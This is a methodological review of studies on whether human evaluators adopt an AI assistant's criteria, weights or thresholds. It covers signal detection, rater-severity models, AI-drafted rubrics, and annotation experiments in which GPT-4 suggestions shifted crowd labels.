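It also matters who scores the features. If evaluators rate originality themselves, researchers can distinguish a change in how evaluators read the criterion from a change in how much weight they give it. A screener who now rates a proposal's originality 7 instead of 8 has changed their reading. If the rating is still 8 but adds less to the overall score, the screener has changed the weight. But people who like a proposal overall may rate all of its features more generously. Having outsiders score the features avoids that problem, but then a change in reading also looks like a change in weight.

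What evaluators say matters to them is an unreliable guide to the standards they apply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings of AI answers by 1,396 people, who had first said how important seven qualities were to them. Ratings were most strongly associated with length, which they had not been asked about. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. People who called a quality important gave hardly any more weight, on average, to the text feature meant to measure it. But they did give higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on that quality, so their stated priorities were not meaningless.

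The study also shows that recovering one person's weights takes a lot of data. Participants had a median of six conversations each, with about four answers to rate in each conversation. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.02. They could see that people across the group differed, especially in how much they rewarded length, but they couldn't tell with any confidence who had which weights.

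An AI's weights are much easier to recover. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to the judgments of several AI judges and found reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986 when it repeated the estimates on separate halves of the data. The weights of different judges correlated at 0.609 on average. An experimenter could therefore measure an assistant's standard quite precisely and find another assistant whose standard is noticeably different.

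### How much evaluators change without an assistant

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen combined a control item with weight recovery. Sixty-three researchers from six departments at Duke University judged research ideas in two waves, usually a few weeks apart. In each wave, every participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea taken from a recent paper close to their field. The human-written idea was the same both times, and no participant knew it would return. Participants scored each idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

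The participants judged AI-written ideas without help from an AI, so the study measures how much evaluators change without such help. This is a baseline for any claim about assistance.

The repeated idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which was not statistically significant. When outliers were removed in seven different ways, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was significant in one case. Despite its title, the paper does not establish that the group as a whole became more generous.

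It does establish that individuals were inconsistent. The reliability of the overall score was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. Clarity ratings were even less stable than originality ratings. The typical error in a single overall score was 1.585 points, from which the smallest change that stands out from one person's noise is

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

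The √2 is there because both the old score and the new one contain error. On a 10-point scale, a person would have to change their mind almost completely for the change to show on one control item. Averaging over 20 items would make a change of about 1 point detectable, if the errors on different items are unrelated.

The researchers found that the changes were not significantly affected by the repeated idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time between waves or the participant's seniority. To see whether familiarity with the survey raised scores, they had a separate group of 24 people rate all seven ideas twice. Scores rose by an average of 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.24 to 0.51, so familiarity could account for the whole 0.44.

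Then they tested whether the weights had changed, by letting the weight of each dimension in the regression differ between waves. None of the eight changes was significant. They conclude that the structure of judgment stayed stable while overall leniency shifted. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but individuals' weights could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. With 14 ideas per person and eight dimensions, the researchers could not check this.

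Between the waves, the researchers also tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and had it choose new ideas for the second wave. On ideas held back from the tuning, its prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted every dimension equally. This is the case in which the AI is adjusted to match people. Its scores came much closer to theirs, and that did not require the people to change.

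The ideas chosen by the tuned AI scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the score for the repeated idea, which served as a control, rose by even more. Zhang, Wang and Chen subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea from their change on the AI's ideas, which left a difference of −0.16 points. Without the control, the tuning would have appeared to succeed. The interval for the corrected figure, −0.77 to 0.45, includes both zero and the original 0.29, because correcting with a single control item adds all of that item's noise. So the tuning may have helped a little, or not at all.

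An assistant could get credit in the same way for a change that would have happened without it. If evaluators' scores rose by 0.4 points over a month of using an AI, this baseline would give little reason to think the AI caused the rise.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Some judgments have a right answer, such as whether code has a bug or a sentence contains a factual error. For these, signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good work from bad from the willingness to flag work as faulty. The theory assumes that each item gives the evaluator an impression of how faulty it is, and that the evaluator flags any item whose impression is stronger than some threshold. Faulty items give stronger impressions on average, but some sound items seem worse than some faulty ones.

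Let H be the share of faulty items that the evaluator flags and F the share of sound items that the evaluator flags by mistake. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the evaluator tells the two kinds of item apart better. The value of c is positive when the evaluator is reluctant to flag items and negative when the evaluator is ready to flag them. Most authors call c the "criterion", but this report uses that word for a feature such as originality. The threshold of 0.89 among the novices who learned to spot blast cells was a value of c.

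Suppose a rater checks AI answers for errors before and after a month with a strict assistant, alone both times. Here are two ways the rater could have changed:

| | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| After, if only the threshold moved | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| After, if only sensitivity improved | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

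The rater catches more errors in both cases. But if the rater has only adopted the assistant's stricter threshold, they are no better at recognising errors and now wrongly flag almost twice as many sound answers. If half of the answers are faulty, overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%.

The usual formula for d′ assumes that impressions of the two kinds of item are equally spread out. When they aren't, a pure change in threshold can look like a change in ability. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that d′ fell when researchers told airport screeners to flag bags more readily, an instruction that should move only the threshold. An alternative measure that allows for unequal spread did not change significantly. The formulas for these measures also fail for anyone who flags every faulty item or no sound ones. For that reason, *Human-algorithm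 teaming in face recognition* reports the measures only for whole groups. Calculating them for individuals requires many items per person.

Sensitivity (d′) measured during assistance is hard to interpret because it reflects the person and the computer together. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, d′ was highest when the computer's prompts were correct and lowest when they were wrong. One can measure what the person has learned only by testing them with the computer switched off.

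Signal detection is most useful for fact-checking, code review and similar work. It can't settle whether a grant screener gives originality too much weight, because nobody has the right answer.

### Tracking severity over time

Educational testers have long known that some markers are harsher than others, and they have models for adjusting marks accordingly. The standard one is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives as

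log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

The left side is the log of the odds that a piece of work gets score k instead of the score just below it. The odds rise with the ability of the person who did the work (θ) and fall with the difficulty of the task (δ), the severity of the marker (λ) and the difficulty of reaching that score (τₖ). If an essay has an even chance of getting a 4 instead of a 3, a 0.5 rise in the marker's severity lowers that chance to 38%.

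The basic model assumes that each marker's severity is constant. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, instead gives each marker a separate severity for each day or session, usually close to the previous one. This makes gradual drift easier to detect when data are scarce. In simulations with only two markers per essay, the typical error in estimated severity was 0.28, compared with 0.40 when sessions were modeled as unrelated. To study drift in human markers, Uto also recruited people and told them to distort their marking in set ways, such as becoming stricter every day. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) raises the possibility that severity also depends on the work a marker has just seen, which the basic model ignores.

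An analyst can treat the AI as another marker, which puts its severity on the same scale as everyone else's, and check whether a teacher's severity is approaching it. Estimating severity separately for each criterion would also show whether the teacher has become stricter about originality in particular.

Adjusting for reviewers' severity can reveal a change that raw scores hide. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings made over five months. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw scores levelled off, and the AI seemed to have stopped improving. After the adjustment, Zhang and Esposito found that the AI's scores had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

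They could make this adjustment because the reviewers' batches overlapped and they assumed each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both reviewers had become stricter by the same amount, the scores would have looked the same as if the AI had got worse.

Severity models have a serious limitation for studying AI assistants. When a whole team uses the same AI, its members may all drift in the same direction, and the model will show this as a change in the work. To detect the drift, researchers need either markers who don't use the AI or old essays that everyone marks again.

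### Randomising the assistant

A randomised experiment combining these methods would give the clearest answer. Evaluators first judge a set of proposals alone. The experimenter then randomly assigns each evaluator to one of several assistants with different standards, or to no assistant, and everyone works through the same proposals for some weeks. Finally, everyone judges new proposals alone, with some control items mixed in.

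Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average, so ordinary instability should affect them equally. Testing everyone alone rules out copying. Keeping the AI unchanged throughout ensures that it didn't move toward the people. Because all the groups see the same proposals, a different mix of work can't explain a difference between them.

The screener and the AI from earlier can show how the analysis would work. Suppose that all the evaluators start with the screener's weights, and that the final test produces these averages:

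| | Originality | Rigour | Completeness | Distance to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All evaluators at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Assisted group afterwards | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Unassisted group afterwards | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The distance, summed over the criteria as before, is 0.18 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.36 for the assisted group, which is 0.24 less than at the start. A simple before-and-after study would conclude that the evaluators had moved 40% of the way to the AI. But the unassisted group also moved 0.06 closer, perhaps because many of the proposals lacked budgets. The effect of assistance is the difference between the groups:

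0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18, and 0.18 / 0.60 = 30% of the initial gap

Verdicts alone could easily miss this. Both groups would now reject both of the proposals used earlier to compare the screener with the AI.

The summed distance has a flaw when the weights are noisy. Errors in either direction usually add to it, so evaluators who merely became more consistent could appear to have moved toward the AI. Averaging the weights within each group before calculating the distance, as in the table, reduces the problem. Another solution is to measure how far the group has travelled along the straight line from its old weights to the AI's:

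share of the way = (w_after − w_before) · (w_AI − w_before) / |w_AI − w_before|²

The dot means multiplying the changes criterion by criterion and adding the products. This gives 40% for the assisted group and 10% for the unassisted group, so the difference is again 30%. Here, errors away from the AI count as negative and tend to cancel out errors toward it.

An experiment with only one assistant could not rule out that any assistant makes people pay more attention to completeness, for example because they now read proposals alongside a form. Adding a group whose assistant favors originality, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, would test this. If its members also shifted toward completeness, the AI's standard would not be the cause. If they shifted toward originality while the other group shifted toward completeness, it would be hard to think of a cause other than the AI's standard. Zhang,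 Wang and Chen suggest a similar comparison for their own question, in which some participants would see ideas chosen to go against their earlier ratings.

Such assistants are not hard to build. An experimenter can have one AI score each criterion and then combine the scores with whatever weights the experiment requires. *JudgeProfile* tested this kind of reweighting on AI judges. The experimenter can also change thresholds through the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models judge whether texts were written by AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. The threshold moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models were not already giving nearly every text the same answer, while sensitivity moved reliably in only three of them.

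Evaluators who work together may need to be assigned as a team. Otherwise, unassisted evaluators could pick up the AI's standard from colleagues who use it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The experiment would then need many teams, because members of one team are not independent of each other.

Even without that complication, the experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose each evaluator judges 20 proposals in the final test, the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an overall score contains about as much noise as in the Duke study. The standard error of one person's weight for originality would then be about 1.6 / (2 × √20) = 0.18. The two groups' weights for originality in the worked example differ by only 0.09, half that standard error, which is too little to tell whether a particular evaluator had moved. With 100 evaluators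 in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.025, small enough to detect a difference of 0.09 clearly. Real differences between people would raise the number of evaluators needed.

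## Do evaluators take over the criteria an assistant proposes?

Existing studies of whether people adopt an AI's criteria are much simpler than that experiment. Most compare lists of criteria or look at how people edit a list that an AI has written, and few include people who worked without the AI. Their findings are fairly consistent on how AI-written criteria differ from people's. That difference matters because an evaluator who adopts a list identical to their own hasn't changed their standard. There is less evidence on what people do with the AI's list.

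### How an AI's criteria differ from people's

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for judging AI answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts in each field, lay people who had sought expert help in it, and five language models wrote criteria for three scenarios, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading an AI's answer.

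The experts focused on facts, preventing misconceptions and what a reader would learn in the long run. The lay people cared more about whether the answer was usable and well presented. The models mostly produced low-level procedural checks on what the prompt had asked for. When they read the answer, the experts wrote criteria in response to its errors and the lay people wrote criteria in response to its gaps, but the models did neither.

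After reading the answer, all three sources also wrote criteria about features it contained, so their lists became more alike. This makes it harder to detect evaluators drifting toward an assistant's criteria. Suppose a teacher and an AI each list six criteria for essays, and two match. Both then read the same essays and add the same two criteria, about headings and charts. Half of the teacher's criteria now match the AI's, up from a third, although the teacher has never seen the AI's list.

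AI reviews of grant proposals also lean toward procedural checks. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) compared expert reviews of two British proposals with reviews by an OpenAI model. Experienced reviewers considered most of the model's points valid. But on ethics, the model raised specific concerns about data governance, privacy law and environmental sustainability, while the experts usually just wrote that the arrangements were adequate. The experts may have overlooked these matters, or assumed that someone had already checked them.

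The model was also bad at noticing unclear writing, a common complaint among human reviewers. The researchers planted flaws in six proposals, for example by deleting the explanations of acronyms, and scored the AI reviews from 0 to 1 on whether they found each flaw. The average was 0.06 for flaws in clarity and 0.41 for mismatches with the funding call. Thorne and colleagues think language models work out what an unexplained term means instead of flagging it. If so, an assistant may leave a criterion off its list because it has no trouble with something human readers find hard.

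Two proposals with expert reviews are too few to establish a general difference, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, provides much more data. For *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 review 11,560 papers submitted to the 2025 conference. About 45% of the human reviewers' criticisms concerned higher-level matters such as a paper's concepts, contribution or limitations, compared with 38% of the model's. The model's criticisms focused more on procedures.

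They also tried asking for a more expert review. For 600 of the papers, they gave the model a prompt that emphasised the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution and other concerns typical of experts. The share of higher-level criticisms rose only from 38% to 41%. Meanwhile, a score from 1 to 5 for how fully the model argued its criticisms rose from 1.77 to 2.96, when the human reviewers' score was only 1.58. The prompt did more to change how the model argued than what it criticised. (Gemma 3 also classified the criticisms, and people who checked a sample agreed with 78% of its decisions about which were higher-level.)

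Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied reviews that people had actually submitted to the 2026 conference. They selected about 9,000 papers for which detection software classed one review as entirely human and another as entirely AI-written. The human reviews were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The AI-written ones were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. They were also slightly more generous, with an average score of 4.43 compared with 4.13. (The paper's abstract puts this gap at a full point, which doesn't match the averages.)

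Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that AI has begun to change the criteria researchers use to evaluate science. This is true for anyone submitting a paper, since the criteria applied to it now depend partly on whether its reviewers used AI. But the study doesn't show that any reviewer's own standard changed, because a reviewer who submits an AI's text may not have adopted its criteria or even read them closely.

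*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) most directly measures what AI-written lists of criteria leave out. Annotators wrote rubrics for 1,147 tasks from the instructions alone, and five automated methods wrote rubrics for the same tasks. The automated rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and 54% to 76% of the automated items matched nothing on the human lists.

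In one task, a user asked how much 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. By the human rubric, a good answer would point out the missing rate and ask for it. The AI-written rubric covered the arithmetic instead. An AI judge using it preferred an answer that assumed a 3% rate to one that asked the user for the rate.

An item the annotators left out isn't necessarily wrong. The human lists contained only the criteria a senior reviewer had kept, so another person's list wouldn't have matched them perfectly either. Still, AI judges picked the answer people preferred 22 to 28 percentage points more often with human rubrics than with their own, and the gap was about as large for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers chose difficult cases, including many in which the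 worse answer looked better.

### What people do with an AI's list

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people adopt a list that an AI proposes. Four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India, and began by agreeing on a list of topics to look for. Drawing up this list is much like drafting a rubric, because it determines what people look for in everything they read afterwards, although topics are not criteria of quality.

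Two of the experts received 22 topics that GPT-4 had found in the interviews, along with transcripts marked up to show where each topic appeared. The other two received plain transcripts. Each expert first made a list alone, then combined it with their partner's, and finally all four agreed on a single list.

The aided experts at first questioned the model's topics, which were rather general, but grew more comfortable with them. They mostly grouped or deleted these topics and added few new ones. They finished with 12 topics, while the unaided pair had 27.

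Those totals exaggerate how much the experts differed as individuals. Working alone, the aided experts had listed 14 and 12 topics, and the unaided experts 14 and 21. Much of the gap appeared when the partners combined their lists. The unaided experts had 8 topics in common and kept everything:

14 + 21 − 8 = 27

The aided experts had 6 in common, so keeping everything would have given them

14 + 12 − 6 = 20

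They cut the list to 12 instead. Starting from a long list may have made them see the task as shortening it, or they may have preferred short lists.

The final list, which all four experts agreed on, had 20 topics. Fifteen of them were on the model's list in some form. Eight matched exactly, five combined several of the model's topics, and two were narrower versions of a broad one. The other five were missing from the model's list altogether:

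| Topic missing from the model's list | Share of the first interviews | Share of the later interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society advocacy | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Policing and surveillance | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Policy institutions | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Academia | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Transportation | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Some of the five topics missing from the model's list were minor, but civil society advocacy took up about a sixth of the first interviews, and the experts insisted on including policing and surveillance. The five topics were kept because two of the four experts had worked without the list. If all four had started from it, they might never have noticed the omissions.

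But each group had only two people, so the difference between the pairs could be due to the individuals in them. The model also dates from early 2024, and a newer one might have found some of the missing topics. But the *RubricBench* results suggest that newer models still leave out many of the criteria people consider essential, at least on difficult tasks.

Choi and colleagues then had the experts apply the final list to new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview with the model's suggested labels and another without. Their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.72 with suggestions and 0.44 without. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. The experts therefore followed the model's advice on individual passages, but there is little sign that the influence lasted. When working without suggestions, the two experts who had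 already used them averaged 0.44 agreement with the model, compared with 0.43 for the two who started without them. But two people per group are too few to rule out a lasting effect.

The aided experts edited their list by grouping and deleting items. Teachers who edited a draft rubric the same way would not add the criteria it lacked, and a draft can lack many. One of the automated methods in *RubricBench* generated about 15 items per task. About 11 of these matched nothing on the human list, and the rest covered slightly less than half of it. If a teacher who would have written five criteria started from a draft like this and only deleted the irrelevant items, the final rubric would contain two or three of the five.

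Teachers seem to like AI-drafted rubrics but find them awkward to change. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in which 25 school teachers wrote a rubric for a programming exercise and then generated another with MagicSchool, an AI tool for teachers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the teachers rated the AI's rubric 3.81 on average for including the right focus areas. They rated the tool only 2.75 for how easily they could add, remove or revise criteria, the lowest of the reported ratings.

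One of the teachers' complaints was that the AI had treated an optional feature of the exercise as a main criterion. They were well placed to notice such problems because they had already written a rubric of their own. Some expected experienced colleagues to refine the AI's drafts and novices to copy and paste them. The study collected opinions about the rubrics, so it can't show how many of the AI's criteria the teachers would have kept.

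Many teachers seem to change very little of the feedback that AI drafts for their students. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examined 1,349 pieces of feedback that an AI had drafted for 117 teachers. The teachers left about 80% unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited anything, while about a tenth edited more than two-thirds of what they received. Feedback on one student's work is less important than a rubric for the whole class, and the teachers may have left much of it alone because it was good. But if they treat rubrics the same way, about half of them would use the AI's criteria unchanged.

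In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), software developers more actively edited AI-drafted rubrics for judging whether a code change really fixed a bug. They revised ten rubrics that were too closely tied to the known correct fix and removed factual errors from nine. No draft needed a complete rewrite, and the researchers conclude that developers should refine AI drafts instead of writing rubrics from scratch. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes an automated method for writing rubrics, also recommends that experts review and improve the method's output, because this saves a great deal of time.

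Editing a proposed rubric probably saves time, but a list of edits doesn't show what people would have written from scratch. The developers could also compare each rubric with a known correct fix, so errors were easier for them to find than they would be for a teacher or grant screener.

### When the AI rewrites a person's criteria

An evaluator can also write the criteria first and then ask an AI to make them clearer. The rewriting can still change what a criterion means, though this approach seems safer because the person has chosen what goes on the list.

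Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested this with 2,593 criteria for judging AI-written research reports. People wrote and reviewed all the criteria without AI drafts, partly because the researchers worried that people who only checked an AI's rubric would be anchored by it. A language model then expanded each criterion with qualifications and examples. AI judges graded reports with both versions of the criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human graders'.

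They measured agreement with the macro F1 score, which is 1 when the AI and human verdicts match perfectly. It gives equal importance to each possible verdict, such as "satisfied" or "not satisfied", however common that verdict is. The scores for reports from three research tools were:

| Source of the reports | Human wording | AI-expanded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Google's Gemini | 0.76 | 0.56 |
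| OpenAI | 0.72 | 0.53 |

These figures are for simple yes-or-no verdicts. When graders could also mark a criterion as partly satisfied, agreement fell from about 0.56 to between 0.37 and 0.42. Across all the comparisons, the expansion reduced agreement by 15 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. (The paper gives the range as 15–20%.)

In a separate comparison, adding a few short, relevant examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to four points, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the drop. Sharma and colleagues think the AI's additions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the human graders used the original wording, as seems likely, the AI judges were in effect applying a different standard. A teacher who asked an AI to polish a finished rubric could likewise end up with a different standard, even if every criterion was still on the list.

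The teacher might not discover this by checking whether the new rubric produces more consistent marks. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model split rubrics into smaller criteria and clarified some of the ones that a panel of AI judges disagreed on most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

### Adopting an AI's reasons without changing the choice

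Evaluators may also adopt an AI's criteria to explain a decision without letting those criteria affect it. Wang, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative Processes, Collaboration, and Creative Confidence*, found something like this among 30 design students in six teams. Each team ranked three or four of its own ideas for services in space missions. An AI tool called ProSight then scored every idea on five dimensions, such as creative divergence and aesthetic quality, and briefly explained each score. The teams discussed the results and settled on a final ranking.

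The AI's feedback rarely changed a team's preferences, but it changed how the students compared and justified their ideas. The students said it brought up criteria they had overlooked and put into words concerns they already had. Most treated it as a second opinion and checked its suggestions against their goals.

In the earlier weighted sum, a criterion that appears only in the explanation has a weight of zero. It could still become important later, for example if a team uses its written reasons to help judge the next set of ideas. The study ended after one workshop, so it can't show whether that happens.

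The study may also have understated the AI's effect on the teams' choices and overstated its effect on their reasons. The teams had studied ProSight's rubric before they made their first ranking, so its criteria may already have influenced what the researchers counted as the teams' own preferences. The AI's rankings were also fairly similar to the teams' from the start, with a correlation of 0.58, which gave the teams fewer occasions to change their minds. And the teams had to cite at least one of the AI's statements when they recorded their response to it, so its criteria were bound to appear in their written reasons.

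The students' average rating of their creative confidence fell from 4.17 to 3.58 out of 5 after the AI-assisted stage, and their rating of their teamwork fell from 4.40 to 3.78. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussing the AI's explanations under time pressure made it harder for teams to coordinate their work. But every team used the AI, and a second round of discussion without it might also have produced new reasons and tired the students.

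## Does assistance change how evaluators read and weigh criteria they already have?

Many evaluators don't choose their criteria. Exam boards give markers a rubric, and companies give data labelers a list of definitions. An assistant that suggests labels or verdicts adds no criteria, but each suggestion reflects an interpretation of the existing ones. After seeing enough suggestions, evaluators might adopt the assistant's interpretations or change how much weight they give each criterion.

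In experiments with fixed criteria, how readily people followed an AI varied. In one, groups of annotators applied more than 80% of the labels it suggested. In another, graders whose first grade differed from the AI's overrode it about 80% of the time. These experiments recorded verdicts that people gave while they could see the AI's suggestions, so any change in how they read or weighed the criteria can be inferred only from which verdicts changed and which stayed the same.

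### Labelling conversations about vaccination

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task in which people can reasonably disagree about what a criterion covers. They registered their plans in advance and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from 2022 group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination decisions. For each excerpt, they chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" for a speaker who mentioned a workplace as a factor in health decisions. Community workers had already written the labels and their definitions.

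Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as the crowd's decision if at least three of them applied it. One group worked without suggestions, and three others saw labels chosen by a late 2023 version of GPT-4. The first of these three saw the labels in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form.

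The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also applied.

| Annotators applying the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 most often when its choices were already highlighted. The ranges are fairly narrow, though, so knowing that the suggestions came from an AI can't have mattered much.

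Annotators who received suggestions still seem to have read the excerpts. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those without suggestions, and they spent longer on each excerpt (66 to 79 seconds on average, compared with 54). Only the assisted groups had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which probably took some of the extra time. They also felt more confident in their answers.

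Majority voting makes the change look larger than it was for individuals. Suppose each of five annotators has a 30% chance of applying a label to an excerpt. At least three of them will then apply it 16% of the time. If a suggestion doubles each person's chance to 60%, a majority will apply the label 68% of the time, more than four times as often as before.

### Higher scores for an unchanged model

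Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure is the F1 score, which appeared earlier in its macro version. For a single label, it is

F1 = 2 × (excerpts that both labelled) / (excerpts the model labelled + excerpts the people labelled)

The F1 score ranges from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. Suppose GPT-4 applies a label to 20 excerpts and unassisted annotators apply it to 10, with 7 in common. The F1 score is 14/30, or 0.47. If annotators who see GPT-4's suggestions apply the label to 18 excerpts, 15 of them in common with GPT-4, the score rises to 30/38, or 0.79, even though GPT-4's labels are the same.

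In the experiment, GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 against those of the crowd that had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against a separate group that had seen its suggestions. Anyone who used the assisted labels as the correct answers would greatly overestimate both models, and a model trained on those labels would learn the AI's choices as if they were people's.

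The size of the increase depended on the label, as these examples for GPT-4 show.

| Label | F1 against unassisted crowd | F1 against assisted crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

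If the annotators had copied every suggestion, all the scores would have been close to 1. They evidently found GPT-4's use of some labels more acceptable than its use of others.

### Copying, noticing or reading differently

The label "Basing decisions on data" covers speakers who considered data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. The unassisted crowd applied it to 4 excerpts, and the crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list applied it to 19. A health department using the unassisted crowd's labels would conclude that data hardly mattered to these speakers. It would find data tied for second among the personal motivations for getting vaccinated if it used the assisted crowd's labels instead.

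One explanation is that the annotators began to read the criterion more broadly. Suppose a speaker says that everyone in their building who had the vaccine was fine. Many people wouldn't call that data. After seeing GPT-4 apply the label to a few such remarks, an annotator might decide that personal observations count as evidence and look for them in other excerpts.

But the annotators could also have deferred to GPT-4 while keeping their own reading. An annotator who thinks the label fits poorly may still accept it because the AI seems competent and the excerpt is ambiguous.

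Or they may have overlooked the label until GPT-4 suggested it. With 20 labels to consider for every excerpt, people are bound to miss some that they would agree fit. In that case, the suggestions helped them apply their existing standard more thoroughly.

All of these would raise agreement with GPT-4 on the excerpts where it made a suggestion. But annotators with a broader reading of the label would also apply it to excerpts where GPT-4 had not suggested it, while those who were only deferring to GPT-4 would not.

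The counts for "Basing decisions on data" are weak evidence on this question. The paper reports that GPT-4 applied the label to only 12 excerpts, so the assisted crowd must have applied at least 7 of its 19 labels without a suggestion, compared with 4 in total for the unassisted crowd. However, the reported F1 scores imply that GPT-4 applied the label about 18 times, in which case copying could explain nearly all of the increase. An experiment to settle the question would leave out the suggestions for a random selection of excerpts and test the same people before and after assistance, whereas each of these annotators worked under only one condition.

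Schroeder and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 and the annotators understood some labels differently, particularly "Health education and support", on which they agreed little at first. They argue that GPT-4's help moves the concept people are labelling closer to GPT-4's own. This is true of the finished dataset even if no annotator adopted GPT-4's reading of the criterion, so anyone who later uses the data will be working with something close to that reading.

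Switching to another company's model might not help much. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (an F1 score of 0.62) than either model's labels matched the unassisted crowd's. The models may share an interpretation that people don't, or the crowd's labels may have contained more random errors.

### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

MIT Solve's screeners judge applications on five criteria, some of which leave more room for interpretation than others. In interviews with Lane and colleagues, staff and regular screeners described three as objective: whether the product has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it uses technology. They described the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on.

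The screeners saw no advice, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or its recommendations with written reasons. The next table shows how often they agreed with GPT-4, as calculated from the paper's regression results.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
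| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made a difference only when GPT-4 recommended failing an application on a subjective criterion, where they raised screeners' agreement with the recommendation by about 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). A screener who reads that a product has no prototype can check the application, and the written reason adds little to the recommendation. But there is no fact to check when the judgment is that an application is too weak to be worth a reviewer's time, and a fluent explanation may be enough to persuade an undecided screener.

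Even so, screeners who were given written reasons still passed nearly half of the applications that GPT-4 had failed on subjective grounds. In interviews, screeners said that people tend to give an application the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it.

The results for objective criteria are less certain. When the researchers accounted for some screeners being generally more lenient than others, the effect of recommendations alone was no longer statistically significant. The effects for subjective criteria hardly changed.

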